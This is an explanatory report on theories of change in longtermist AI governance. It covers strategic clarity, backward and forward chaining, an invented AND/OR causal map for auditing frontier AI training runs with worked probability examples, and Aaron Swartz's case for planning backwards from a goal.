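# Theories of Change in Longtermist AI Governance: Working Backwards from Goals and Forwards from the Present

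## What a theory of change is and why AI governance took it up

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an activity is supposed to cause a desired outcome, step by step. Charities, foundations and government agencies write them to plan their work and to check later whether it did any good. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) write them to choose research topics, policies and careers. Some reason backwards from the future they want to something they could do now, while others start with what they could do now and ask where it might lead.

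A charity wants the children at a poor school to learn more, so it decides to serve them free breakfasts. The breakfasts are its output, meaning what the organisation itself produces. The outcome is what other people do differently because of the output, such as children who used to arrive hungry now eating before lessons and paying attention in them. The impact is the final change that matters, in this case children leaving school better at reading and counting than they otherwise would have been. Each step rests on assumptions, which are claims that have to be true for the step to work. Here, the hungry children must be the ones who turn up for breakfast, and hunger must be a large part of what keeps them from learning. If the school's real problem is that it has no maths teacher, the children will not learn maths even if the charity serves every breakfast it planned.

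A diagram of this story would be a causal map, in which boxes are events or conditions and an arrow means that one helps to bring about another. A logic model looks similar but explains less. It lists in columns a programme's inputs (money, staff, a kitchen), activities, outputs and intended results, so a manager can see what to pay for and what to count. A theory of change must also explain why one column should lead to the next and include conditions outside the programme's control, such as the maths teacher. BetterEvaluation, a website of guidance for evaluators, recommends two kinds of reasoning. A change theory explains how the change comes about (fed children concentrate), and an action theory explains how this programme triggers it (free food at eight o'clock reaches the children who need it).

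In practice people blur the line between a theory of change and a logic model. Michael Aird (2020), in *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams*, describes a diagram he helped draw for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future. The team left out the arrows, partly because so many would have cluttered the page. The result is closer to a logic model, and readers have to guess what causes what. The guide *Theories of change* points out that the wider literature has no agreed definition either. It relies on the evaluation specialist Patricia Rogers, for whom every programme is "packed with beliefs, assumptions and hypotheses about how change happens" and a theory of change is the attempt to spell them out.

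### From neighbourhood programmes to effective altruism

The method comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. The Wade Institute's *Theory of Change*, a guide for entrepreneurs, dates it to 1995 and credits Carol Weiss of Harvard and the Aspen Institute, an American policy institute. Weiss was writing about community programmes that tried to improve jobs, schools, housing and health in one neighbourhood at the same time. Evaluators could hardly find a second neighbourhood to compare, and the results might take a decade to appear. She proposed that the people running a programme set out, step by step, how they expected it to work, so that evaluators could check whether the early steps had happened long before the last one was due.

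The theory of change began largely as something to test. It also became a planning tool, and the Wade Institute now teaches it as a way of working backward from a long-term change through every condition that has to hold first. Philanthropy took it up too. The notes to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the theory of change* list articles about it from 2004 to 2017, including Paul Brest on the power of theories of change and Matthew Forti on six pitfalls to avoid. They also list "Philanthropy's Albatross" by G. Albert Ruesga of the Greater New Orleans Foundation, so the method had critics inside philanthropy.

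Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, took the method from the charity world. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains the founders of new charities, told Aird that it strongly recommends a theory of change to every charity in its programme, including research organisations. Research organisations were slower to adopt the method, and when Aird asked around in 2020, he knew of only two that had published a diagram of their theory of change.

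AI governance adopted a version of the idea at about the same time. In *AI Governance*, whose subtitle contains the phrase "theory of impact", Allan Dafoe (2020) describes the subject as how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems. This includes the decisions people make about AI and the institutions that would help them decide well. Governance in this sense covers statutes, but also company rules about when to release a model and researchers' norms about what to publish.

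Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermist AI governance is the AI governance work that people do for this reason. Two civil servants may draft the same rule on testing AI models, one because she worries about fraud next year and the other because he worries about human extinction. Only the second is doing longtermist work, and only he needs to believe in a long chain of steps from the rule to human survival. Nobody will be able to test the end of that chain, so anyone who wants to know whether the work is going well has to identify the steps in between and check those.

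### The problem of strategic clarity

Luke Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) is probably the best-known statement of how hard those steps are to find. Muehlhauser led the AI governance grants of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had worked on the subject since about 2015 and had struggled to spend money on it as quickly as it wanted to. He gave three reasons for this. There were few longtermists in the world, perhaps a few thousand by his estimate, and fewer still had the right skills. The foundation could have paid other people to pursue useful goals for reasons of their own, but it did not know which goals were useful. It also could not easily hand that question to outside researchers, because people approach it differently when they take a longtermist view.

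Muehlhauser lacked a list of intermediate goals. These are more specific and actionable than "reduce extreme AI risk", and people pursue them because reaching them should make the final goal likelier. For many candidates, nobody could say whether success would help or hurt. Slower AI progress, for example, might give safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours on possible goals with veterans of the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress means less existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin). He suspected that agreement had shrunk over the previous few years, though he acknowledged that there were also more veterans who could disagree.

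The missing knowledge is usually called strategic clarity, which means knowing which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Muehlhauser thought a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, such as particular lines of research on making AI systems do what their designers want, and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe. But most judgments about intermediate goals depended on many factors, only a few of which anyone had studied in depth, and on forecasts so long-range that perhaps nobody can make them. Clarity had been easier to reach in the foundation's longtermist work on pandemics, so a concern for the distant future cannot be the only reason it was hard to reach in AI. Muehlhauser's advice for the meantime leaned towards building skills and credibility that would be useful later.

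Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Components of strategic clarity*, distinguishes strategic clarity from strategic consensus and strategic coherence. Consensus means that nearly everyone in the field shares one roadmap. Coherence requires only that different groups' efforts do not undermine one another. One group campaigning for labs to publish their models and another campaigning for labs to withhold them may each have a clear plan, but they have neither consensus nor much coherence. Maas thinks a field could do well, perhaps even better, with several clear but conflicting views, as long as the people who hold them do not interfere with each other. The field still needs at least one account of the world clear enough to act on.

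Maas defines strategic clarity as a sensible and grounded theory of change, one that models both the technology and the policy world in detail and yields a roadmap for the near term. This definition connects a planning tool for charities to the central worry of AI governance. Drawing a diagram isn't enough to provide that clarity. The theory must above all be grounded, and anyone can draw boxes and arrows without evidence that one step leads to the next.

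The field was also tiny, so each researcher's choice of topic mattered more. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. If that was right, each of them made up well over one per cent of the field. However, the figure leaves out a great deal of relevant work because it includes only people with that motive. A commenter on Clarke's post noted that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank on Clarke's list, took a longtermist view of the issues.

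Clarke's guess is not a reliable estimate of the field's size in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long done technical research on AI safety, began shifting towards policy and communications in mid-2023, according to its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that the AI safety movement has risen so far that some people now see effective altruism as a legacy movement.

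The work has changed too. In his 2023 literature survey, *Advanced AI governance*, Maas found more organised writing on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, now publishes such proposals, including *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* and a single standard by which companies could report the risks of using their own models internally. The standard is written to fit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice.

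None of this has settled which goals to aim at. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) still found that the field lacked the clarity to choose between intermediate options. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues write in the IAPS report *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy objectives depend greatly on how one thinks the AI transition could go well. The views they map address takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. A policy that helps with one of these could make another worse. For example, an agency strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would itself hold a great deal of power.

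### Impact, change and victory

Writers in this literature use several related terms interchangeably. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, counts five terms for theories of change and says they are all meant to capture the connection between an immediate intervention or proposal and the eventual goal it should secure. They differ mostly in how much of that connection they cover.

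A path to impact is the smallest unit, a single route from a piece of work to a result. Maas precisely defines a similar concept, the pathway to influence. Some actors, such as leading AI companies and national governments, make decisions that directly shape how advanced AI turns out. Everyone else has to persuade, pay or oblige these actors, and a pathway to influence is a means of doing so. For example, a researcher might use evidence to convince a minister to require safety tests.

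A theory of impact explains why such routes should do good and which to prioritize. In his 2022 post, Maas treats it as the last component of strategic clarity. One first needs an account of the problem and a list of the available options, which one can then compare using the theory of impact. A theory of change, as he uses the term there, includes all of this and the roadmap that follows.

A theory of victory is a complete story of how humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Course notes by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, divide it into an endgame and a plausible strategy for getting there. The endgame is a state of affairs in which existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan what comes next. In 2022, Maas wrote of "a theory of impact or victory" as if the two were the same.

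The difference between a theory of change and a theory of victory still matters in practice. The IAPS reporting standard can have a plausible theory of change (companies report, so regulators learn of dangers and act sooner) without anyone specifying what long-term outcome it should lead to. Someone else may be sure that only a worldwide treaty would prevent catastrophe but have no idea how to start working toward one. That person has part of a theory of victory but still lacks a theory of change. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* asks people in the field to state their endgames openly, and lays out three theories of victory without choosing among them.

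### Three ways in which theories of change differ

Much of the disagreement about theories of change concerns whether to reason backwards from goals or forwards from the present, how far ahead anyone can foresee the steps, and whether the work is basic or applied. Writers in the field mostly discuss these questions separately. Grouping them is a convenient way to sort the disputes, not an established scheme.

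Backward chaining means starting from the goal and repeatedly working out what would have to be true just before, until you reach an action available now. In MIRI's agenda, for example, the goal is to avoid extinction. MIRI considers an eventual halt to the development of dangerous AI the most credible way to do this, and concludes that a halt would require an "off switch", the capacity to monitor the most advanced AI development and restrict it if necessary. Many of the agenda's research questions concern how to design one.

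Forward chaining means starting from present resources and opportunities and working out what they could lead to. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, listed things that states and AI companies can do, such as fund research, set standards, and submit to outside audits. He hoped to notice good actions that an actor would gladly take but would not think of by itself. He offered this as a complement to reasoning backwards from goals. Evaluators use the terms "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" for analyses of the past as well as the future. Copestake (2024), in a talk to the Australian Evaluation Society, calls an analysis forward chaining if it starts from causes and backward chaining if it starts from outcomes.

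A path is foreseeable if its steps resemble things that have happened before. The IAPS reporting standard is an example, since companies in many industries already file reports under several overlapping laws, and regulators have merged such requirements before. A speculative path depends on unprecedented events or on actors nobody can yet name. An example is "defensive acceleration", one of the three theories in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, in which people coordinate the development of technology so that the defensive uses of advanced AI permanently stay ahead of the offensive ones. According to the post, it is hard to predict which uses of a future technology will be defensive and which will be offensive.

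Basic work tries to understand the problem or to choose goals. Clarke calls this end of the spectrum "foundational" and gives the example of estimating how much computing power the human brain uses to judge when transformative AI might arrive and therefore which goals make sense. Applied work designs, advocates or carries out particular policies. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged government to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

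Whether people reason backwards or forwards is separate from whether their work is basic or applied, and from whether its results are predictable or speculative. For example, the windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. As Clarke presents it, the plan serves high-level goals, including weakening the incentive to race and reducing inequality, so one can reach it by reasoning backwards. Drafting such a promise is applied work, but the path is speculative because the promise does nothing until a company earns unprecedented profits.

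Basic research can have a fairly predictable path. *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research questions with a short theory of change for each topic, cites as a model a paper by Freitas-Groff that estimates how long policies last once governments adopt them. There are already funders and campaigners who would use that estimate to decide what to support. Forward reasoning can also lead to quite unforeseeable results. An official might spend ten years earning a reputation for good judgement in case AI policy one day depends on a few decisions in her department. She has started from what she has, but she cannot say what those decisions will be.

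## How a causal map is drawn backwards from a goal

Reasoning backwards from a distant goal adds conditions at every step, so it soon helps to draw them in a diagram. In an invented example, the goal is that no frontier developer starts a training run that an independent auditor judges unsafe. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and a training run is the long and expensive computation that produces one.

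### From the goal to an action

The planner starts by writing the goal as a condition that somebody could observe. "AI is safer" is too vague, because two people could look at the same world and disagree about whether it had come true. The auditing goal is better, but it would be met by default in a world without auditors, since no auditor would ever judge a run unsafe. The top box should therefore say that an independent auditor examines every planned run at every frontier developer, and that no developer starts a run the auditor has judged unsafe. The word "every" makes this demanding, since the goal fails if a single company refuses.

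The goal is also only a means to what people ultimately care about. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Nailing the basics*, a guide to theories of change, illustrates the danger with a vaccination programme in India. A planner who treats vaccination as the goal may choose a district with good clinics, where it is easy to vaccinate many children, over a district with more disease, where the same vaccines would save more lives. Likewise, a campaigner who only counts audited runs might focus on the companies most willing to accept an audit, which are probably the careful ones. The full map therefore needs another arrow, omitted from this example, that runs from the auditing goal to fewer catastrophes and has its own doubts written beside it.

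The next step is to ask what would have to be true just before the goal is reached. The auditor needs a test that can reliably distinguish dangerous training runs from safe ones before they begin. Something must also make developers obey the auditor's verdict. Either a law or voluntary commitments by the companies could do this.

These conditions do not all combine in the same way. To sort them, cross out a box and ask whether the goal could still come about. Without the test it could not, however good the law, because the auditor's verdicts would be guesses. Without the law it still could, as long as the companies kept their commitments. The test and some means of enforcement are jointly necessary (an AND), while the law and the commitments are alternatives (an OR). The top of the map is therefore:

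reliable test AND (law OR company commitments)

It also helps to check the map in the opposite direction, by assuming that the test exists and that a law or a set of commitments is in force, and then asking whether the goal follows. If the goal follows only when the auditor can see the plans, the map is missing a box for that access.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues argue for much the same AND. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They see little purpose in testing a system for danger unless a bad result triggers an enforceable plan, such as pausing the training. Without such a plan, the tests may even do more harm than good, because testers sometimes have to draw out the abilities they are worried about. An AND/OR map can show that a test achieves nothing by itself, but to show that the test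 could make things worse, the planner has to add a separate arrow to a bad outcome.

The mapmaker then repeats the question for each new box, asking what must happen first. Before a regulator can stop an unsafe training run, an auditor must have seen the developer's plans. Before the auditor can see them, the law must cover the developer, and legislators must have passed that law first. The mapmaker stops when a box contains something a person could start next week, such as drafting the audit clause or offering one company a trial audit.

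Planners tend to take steps that are too large. In its guide, Charity Entrepreneurship gives the example of "government introduces and enforces regulation", which should be two boxes because governments sometimes introduce rules without enforcing them. It also advises naming who acts in every box. "Parents bring children to immunisation camps" is better than "children are brought" because it prompts the planner to ask why a parent might stay at home. In the auditing example, "unsafe runs are stopped" would not show whether the planner is relying on a regulator or the company's own board.

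The Compact Institute, which began mapping rival stories of AI's future as graphs in 2026, keeps splitting a claim as long as a reader could accept one part and reject another. It divides "humans remain in the loop" into five claims: a person has a place in the chain of decisions, receives the information needed to judge the decision, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and changes what happens by refusing. Mapmakers still have to decide when to stop, because they could split almost any claim further and nobody can use a map with a thousand boxes.

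After drawing a causal chain, the mapper also needs to look for routes that skip some of its steps. Convergence Analysis did this in a set of diagrams of paths to existential catastrophe. In the basic path, researchers develop hazardous information, the information spreads, someone uses it, and harm follows. The diagrams then add arrows that skip steps. Military scientists could release a pathogen they developed themselves, without the information having to spread first. A pathogen could also escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to use it. Tighter rules on publication would not prevent either kind of release.

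Developers could get round an audit in similar ways, by dividing a large training run into several small ones or by further training a model that passed its audit a year ago. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method of further training that drastically improved a model's performance using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation, so a law that covered only very large runs would not apply to it.

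Every arrow rests on an assumption, which the planner writes beside it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), the closest real counterpart to the example, lists eight assumptions. They include that regulations require independent audits, that they also require action after a worrying result, that audits do not cost too much, that only a few organisations can build the most powerful systems, and that developers do not train their systems to pass the tests.

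The planner should also choose an early sign of success or failure for each condition. The table lists these signs for the test and for both means of enforcement, with four links in each.

| Condition | Assumption | Early sign of success, or of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Test:** auditors can tell in advance which runs are dangerous | Results from small models predict what larger ones will do | Predictions made before a run come true, or the new model surprises everyone |
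| **Law 1:** legislators require an audit before every frontier run | They will accept some cost to their own companies | A committee keeps the audit clause, or deletes it |
| **Law 2:** the law covers every frontier developer | Developers do not move out of its reach | Companies register, or start planning runs abroad |
| **Law 3:** auditors see the plans in time | Developers hand over accurate information | A trial audit gets its documents, or the lawyers are still arguing months later |
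| **Law 4:** the regulator stops runs that auditors judge unsafe | It will confront a large company | It enforces a minor rule, or lets a deadline pass |
| **Companies 1:** every frontier developer promises to accept audits | Each expects its rivals to promise too | Several sign, or one refuses and the others wait |
| **Companies 2:** the auditors are independent | They can afford to lose a client | An auditor keeps its contract after a critical report, or loses it |
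| **Companies 3:** auditors see the plans in time | Developers trust them with trade secrets | Auditors receive full plans, or a summary |
| **Companies 4:** developers obey when it is expensive | Breaking the promise would cost them more than the delay | A company postpones a small project after a bad audit, or rewrites its promise |

A sign is useful only if it could show a lack of progress. "We publish a report on audits" will come true even if no legislator reads the report. Progress was easier to check in the Indian vaccination programme, where evaluators could visit a camp to see if it was open and count the children who came back for a second dose. AI audits offer fewer things to count, so the signs in the table require more judgement.

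The last step is to mark the weakest link. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests colouring boxes or arrows by confidence, ideally with a probability on each. In this example the weakest link is the test. Apollo Research thought in 2023 that audits could at best prove that a dangerous capability was present, not that it was absent. The test here is harder still because it must judge an AI model that does not exist yet, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field lacked good models for predicting capabilities.

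### Putting probabilities on the map

Rough probabilities let a planner compare different parts of the map to work on. In this example, which uses invented figures, each of the four links in the law route has a probability of 0.8, as does each link in the company route, and the test has a probability of 0.2.

A route works only if all four of its links hold, so its chance of working is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If the law were the only route, the probability of reaching the goal would be only 0.2 × 0.41, or about 0.082, even though every step but one will probably succeed.

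The company route adds a second chance of success, which we assume for now is independent of the first. Each route fails with probability 0.59, so both fail with probability 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35. At least one works with probability 0.65, which raises the goal's probability to 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.130. A third route with the same four links, such as firms that rent out computing power refusing to host unaudited runs, would raise it to 0.159. Each new route adds less than the one before, and no number of routes can raise the probability above 0.2, because all of them depend on the test.

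If researchers raise the test's chance from 0.2 to 0.3 instead, two routes are enough to give 0.195, nearly as much as the 0.2 from making the law route certain to succeed. Raising a single link in the law route by the same 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, takes the total from 0.130 to only 0.136, about an eleventh of the gain from improving the test.

The map shows how much a success would be worth, but the planner still has to estimate what it would cost. Raising the test's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 makes it 50% more likely, but might take a hundred researchers several years. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 elsewhere on the map might take one good lawyer. If the research costs twenty times as much as the legal work, the legal work is better value, so not everyone should work on the test. The arithmetic does rule out a strategy in which everyone opens new routes and nobody works on the one thing that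 all the routes need.

The number of boxes can distort the result too. If a planner splits each of the four links into two and writes 0.8 beside all eight, the route's chance drops from 0.41 to 0.17, although nothing in the world has changed. The parts of a split link have to multiply back to the original figure, so each half of a 0.8 link should get about 0.89. The right probability for each link is the chance that it holds *given that the earlier ones already do*. A regulator may seem unlikely to stop a run today, but it should seem more likely to do so once legislators have passed a law telling it to.

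Multiplying separate estimates goes wrong partly because links within a route often have a common cause. Politicians who care enough to pass an audit law may also care enough to fund the regulator, so a law that passes is more likely to be enforced. If all four links, each with a 0.8 chance of holding, always held or failed together, the route's chance would be 0.8, not 0.41.

A common cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes and weakens the plan. The law and the company commitments both depend on how worried the public is about AI. Suppose that people are worried in half of possible futures, where each route works with probability 0.7, and calm in the other half, where each works with probability 0.12. Each route still has an average chance of 0.41. But the two now tend to fail in the same futures, so the goal's probability is 0.114, down from 0.130 when the routes were treated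 as independent. If they always failed together, the second route would add nothing to the original 0.082.

Apollo Research applies the same reasoning to the audits. It wants several independent audits of the same system, with methods as uncorrelated as possible, because auditors who use the same test will miss the same dangers.

The test is not independent of the routes either. Apollo Research hopes that vivid evidence of dangerous behaviour would persuade policymakers to require safety measures. If so, a better test would also make the law more likely. Company commitments might make the law less likely, if legislators decide that a voluntary scheme is good enough. The company route may also be weaker than 0.41. Apollo Research expects a race to the bottom if developers choose their own auditors, and it compares an auditor with only a few large clients to financial auditors before the 2008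 crisis.

An organisation's impact is the difference between the goal's probability with its work and without it, not any of these totals. Suppose a think tank helps draft the audit law and the goal eventually comes about. If its drafting raised one link in the law route from 0.7 to 0.8, the total rose from 0.124 to 0.130, and the think tank added 0.006. If another group would have drafted the same clause a month later, the think tank added almost nothing. This is a good reason to follow BetterEvaluation and put other people's programmes on the map too.

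The difference also depends on what others are doing. Raising the test's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.065 to the goal's probability if both routes exist, 0.041 if only one does, and nothing if there is no way to enforce the verdict. The researchers who built the test and the campaigners who won the law could both truthfully say that the goal would have failed without them, so a funder who added their claims together would count the same success twice.

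### How published maps are drawn

Few published maps contain all of this, and several run in the other direction. Sharkey and colleagues work backwards from the effects that AI systems have on the world. These effects come from a system's behaviour, which depends on what the system is able and inclined to do, and on its *affordances*, meaning the resources and opportunities available to it, such as internet access. Its abilities and inclinations depend on the internal structure that training has produced, and so on the data and computing power used in training. Decisions about security, about who may use the system and about how to train it come further back, and the institutions, regulations and norms that shape those decisions come furthest back. Five kinds of audit cover different parts of the chain, from tests of the system itself to reviews of how a company or regulator is governed.

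Tracing harm to its direct causes influenced when Sharkey and colleagues wanted audits to happen. Earlier frameworks mainly distinguished between training a system and deploying it to users. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this distinction matters only because deployment usually gives a system more affordances. A system that learns by interacting with the real world may already have dangerous affordances during training. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to widen a system's affordances, even if nobody outside the company will use the system.

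Their chain is incomplete as a plan. It lists what determines an AI system's effects, but not which conditions are all required and which are alternatives, how likely each one is, or who should do what next. Apollo Research's separate theories of change fill some of these gaps with a path to impact for each kind of audit and the list of assumptions described above.

Meta's safety framework also works backwards, from a set of catastrophic outcomes to the causal pathways that could produce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Meta's method of risk modelling at 39 per cent and suggests identifying the individual steps of each pathway more precisely, using event trees or fault trees. Engineers draw a fault tree backwards from an accident, using AND and OR much as in the auditing example. They draw an event tree forwards from an initial failure, with a branch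 at each safeguard for whether it works.

A planner who starts from a catastrophe has to swap the ANDs and ORs before using the map to choose a policy. If a terrorist needs both a capable model and laboratory skills, the government can prevent the attack by denying him either one, so the terrorist's AND becomes an OR for the government. If he could get the model by either stealing or downloading it, the government has to close both routes to keep the model from him.

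Convergence Analysis drew its catastrophe diagrams forwards, from the development of a technology to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. It then used green arrows to link each intervention to the step it targets. Seed banks, for example, are linked to recovery after a collapse, which shows that they would be useless if a catastrophe killed everyone at once. The diagrams leave out feedback, such as a smaller disaster that makes researchers more careful with the next technology. They also contain no estimates of risk, though the post suggests using them in more detailed models that would.

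Convergence Analysis's diagram of its own theory of change, which omits arrows partly to avoid clutter, is much less useful to a planner. Without arrows there are no ANDs or ORs, so a planner cannot find a shared weak link or calculate anything. Nothing in Aird's *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams* indicates that the team worked backwards. When the organisation later relaunched, it promised an "outcome-based" strategic plan, which sounds like a plan that starts from the result.

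The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small group that works on forecasting, kept the arrows in its diagrams, which made the diagrams cluttered. They run forwards from two activities, forecasting and evaluating other people's projects. Forecasting is supposed to do good mainly by influencing decisions and by identifying talented forecasters who go on to do valuable work. Evaluations are supposed to improve how existing projects are carried out and how people choose between them. QURI put its best guesses about the main pathways in bold, so that a critic could dispute those without disputing the rest.

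Ozzie Gooen, who worked there, thought the content was broadly right but that many people would find the diagrams hard to follow. He suggested running everything from left to right, using right-angled arrows and cutting perhaps 30 per cent of the boxes. He also found some of the choices about which causal paths to draw rather ad hoc, which clearer arrows would not fix. Drawing backwards might help a little, since each box is then included only if it is necessary for the next one. It would not keep the map small, as the auditing example already has nine conditions and has not yet reached tasks that anyone could carry out. One remedy is to publish a simple map for outsiders and keep the detailed one for the people who use it to make decisions.

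*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map, whose purpose is instead to set out the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, moves on to how very capable AI might arrive and how fast it might improve, and ends with ways in which humanity could lose control. So it runs roughly forwards, towards unwanted outcomes. The project's software can combine boxes with AND, OR and NOT, and incorporate probability estimates.

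An arrow from one item to another in the MTAIR map means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, learning that a company has hired fifty auditors might make an observer more confident that it takes safety seriously, but forcing a careless company to hire fifty auditors would not make it care about safety. A planner who read every arrow as causal would sometimes try to change things that are only symptoms.

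A later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses Bayesian networks, which can handle links that are not independent. Each box in such a network has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the boxes that feed into it. In the auditing example, the table for the law could give one probability if the public is worried and another if it is calm. But the tables grow quickly. A box with three yes-or-no conditions feeding into it needs eight figures, and a box with ten needs 1,024, most of which somebody would have to guess.

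The Compact Institute's maps start from other people's scenarios, such as one in which AI companies race ahead and another in which AI spreads slowly through the economy. Its staff break each scenario into separate claims, link them and look for the claim where two scenarios diverge. They can then place a proposed policy between two linked claims and ask whether it would break the link. They have not built these maps backwards from a goal, but they suggest that people who design positive futures could do so.

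Even a careful planner who draws only one map may favour a policy that looks good only because of an assumption shared by the whole map. Comparing several maps exposes that assumption. A proposal to nationalise the leading AI projects, for instance, assumes that the technology is concentrated in few enough places for a government to take control of it. The auditing plan relies on the same assumption. If hundreds of groups could train a frontier model, the law and the company commitments would probably miss some of them, and a better test would do little to help.

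## The case for working backwards from the goal

Drawing a causal map backwards from a goal is slow, and its advocates think many plans fail because nobody did it. In *Theory of Change*, a well-known statement of this view that isn't about AI, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz (2010) claimed that skill at developing a theory of change is what separates effective people from ineffective ones.

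Swartz's example is someone who wants to cut the US defence budget. A blogger with this goal will write a blog post, a professional writer will write a book, and an academic will publish papers. Swartz calls this a theory of action, because people start from what they know how to do and look for a way to apply it to the goal. A theory of change starts from the goal and works backwards to the actions needed to achieve it. These correspond to what this report calls forward chaining and backward chaining.

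Swartz works backwards from a smaller budget. Congress would have to pass one, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Politicians need a reason to vote for it. They might think it is right, expect it to help them get re-elected, or feel pressure from their peers. Swartz pursues the first reason. If a stranger stopped Nancy Pelosi in a corridor to explain why she should cut the budget, she would only smile and nod, because she has no reason to trust him. The campaigner therefore has to find people whom politicians trust and work out how to persuade them. Somebody must also draft a bill, get it introduced, and win the votes of politicians who like the general idea but may not like this version of it. A blog post could still be part of the plan if the right people read it.

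Swartz does not set out his argument formally, but it relies on three premises:

1. Most of the things a person could do have little or no effect on the goal.
2. Habit and skill lead people to choose familiar actions, whether or not those are the ones that matter.
3. Only reasoning from the goal exposes the necessary conditions that a plan is missing.

The first premise is easy to believe about a narrow goal, since almost nothing a blogger could do this afternoon would change a vote in Congress. In an earlier post, *A Theory of Change* (2008), Swartz complained that most campaign groups have a couple of first steps (write to your congressman) and a couple of last ones (stop emitting carbon), and seem to expect a miracle in between. But he had no data on how many actions are useless, and he accepted that the Washington organisations he criticised did some good with their millions.

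The premise is weaker for a goal as broad as preventing human extinction, because many actions might help a little. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Preventing a catastrophe requires international coordination, which requires politicians, who listen to the public, which includes your friends and family. So talking to your friends and family about extinction risk is a step toward the goal. The post accepts this story as entirely sound, but says it doesn't show whether talking to them is the best thing you could do.

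In a comment, the writer compares influence to an archery target. If the goal is a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre and their closest advisers are in the next ring. Each ring has perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the impact of the one inside it, so a policy writer whom the advisers read, two rings out, has between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of a president's impact. If these guesses are roughly right, the familiar action usually achieves something, but another might achieve a hundred times more. That is enough to support Swartz's conclusion, but it also requires the planner to estimate how much each action would achieve, and a chain of conditions cannot provide those estimates.

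Several writers have noticed the habits described in the second premise among their friends and colleagues, though they haven't measured them. *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* applies Swartz's distinction to careers, and says that many people who want to improve the world consider only the paths they already see as open to them and choose the one that looks most like helping. *The gap between prestige and impact* describes people who want to learn to build great software but spend their days writing code that their supervisor will call good, because that is easier to judge.

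People also have a good reason to do what they are used to, because they do it better. Suppose a good book has a 2 per cent chance of changing the budget and expert lobbying has a 5 per cent chance. If a novelist who has never met a politician would have only a 0.5 per cent chance by lobbying, she should write the book. Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy* acknowledges that it can help to start from what a person can do when that person has distinctive abilities and is likely to act on good ideas.

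The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. A forward planner who pictured herself handing Pelosi a paper would notice just as quickly that trust was missing. Working backwards instead helps by making it harder to stop early. Someone reasoning forwards can stop as soon as the story sounds promising ("my blog post will raise awareness"), but someone who starts from the vote has to explain every step in between before reaching the blog post.

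Working backwards can also reveal that a supposed condition is unnecessary. Daniel Tan (2026), in *Notes*, calls such conditions "fake prerequisites". He left an email about his postdoctoral plans unanswered because it seemed he had to figure out his whole future before replying. Similarly, a campaigner could decide that no country can regulate AI before there is a worldwide treaty, and so ignore national laws that might make a treaty easier to reach. She can check this assumption by asking whether a national law could pass without the treaty.

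The chain may also never reach anything the planner can do. Swartz applied his method to his wish to write a bestseller, and a commenter, Seth Finkelstein, replied that it might lead back to "nobody knows how to do it". Learning this before writing the book is better than learning it afterwards, but the author still has no plan.

Swartz's career only partly fits his advice. A commenter on *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* pointed out that Swartz helped develop RSS, a format for following websites, and Creative Commons, a set of licences for sharing work, because he thought good public conversation mattered. He had a goal and a belief about what would serve it, but could not have known all the steps in between.

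### Theories of victory as starting points

"Humanity survives advanced AI" is much harder to work backwards from than a clear goal like shrinking the defence budget, because so many different futures would satisfy it. *John Bridge's Shortform* attributes the difficulty partly to unanswered questions in political philosophy about where we want to end up. Bridge thinks these questions help explain why longtermist lawyers have only a few concrete policy proposals. A theory of victory gives the planner a more definite place to start.

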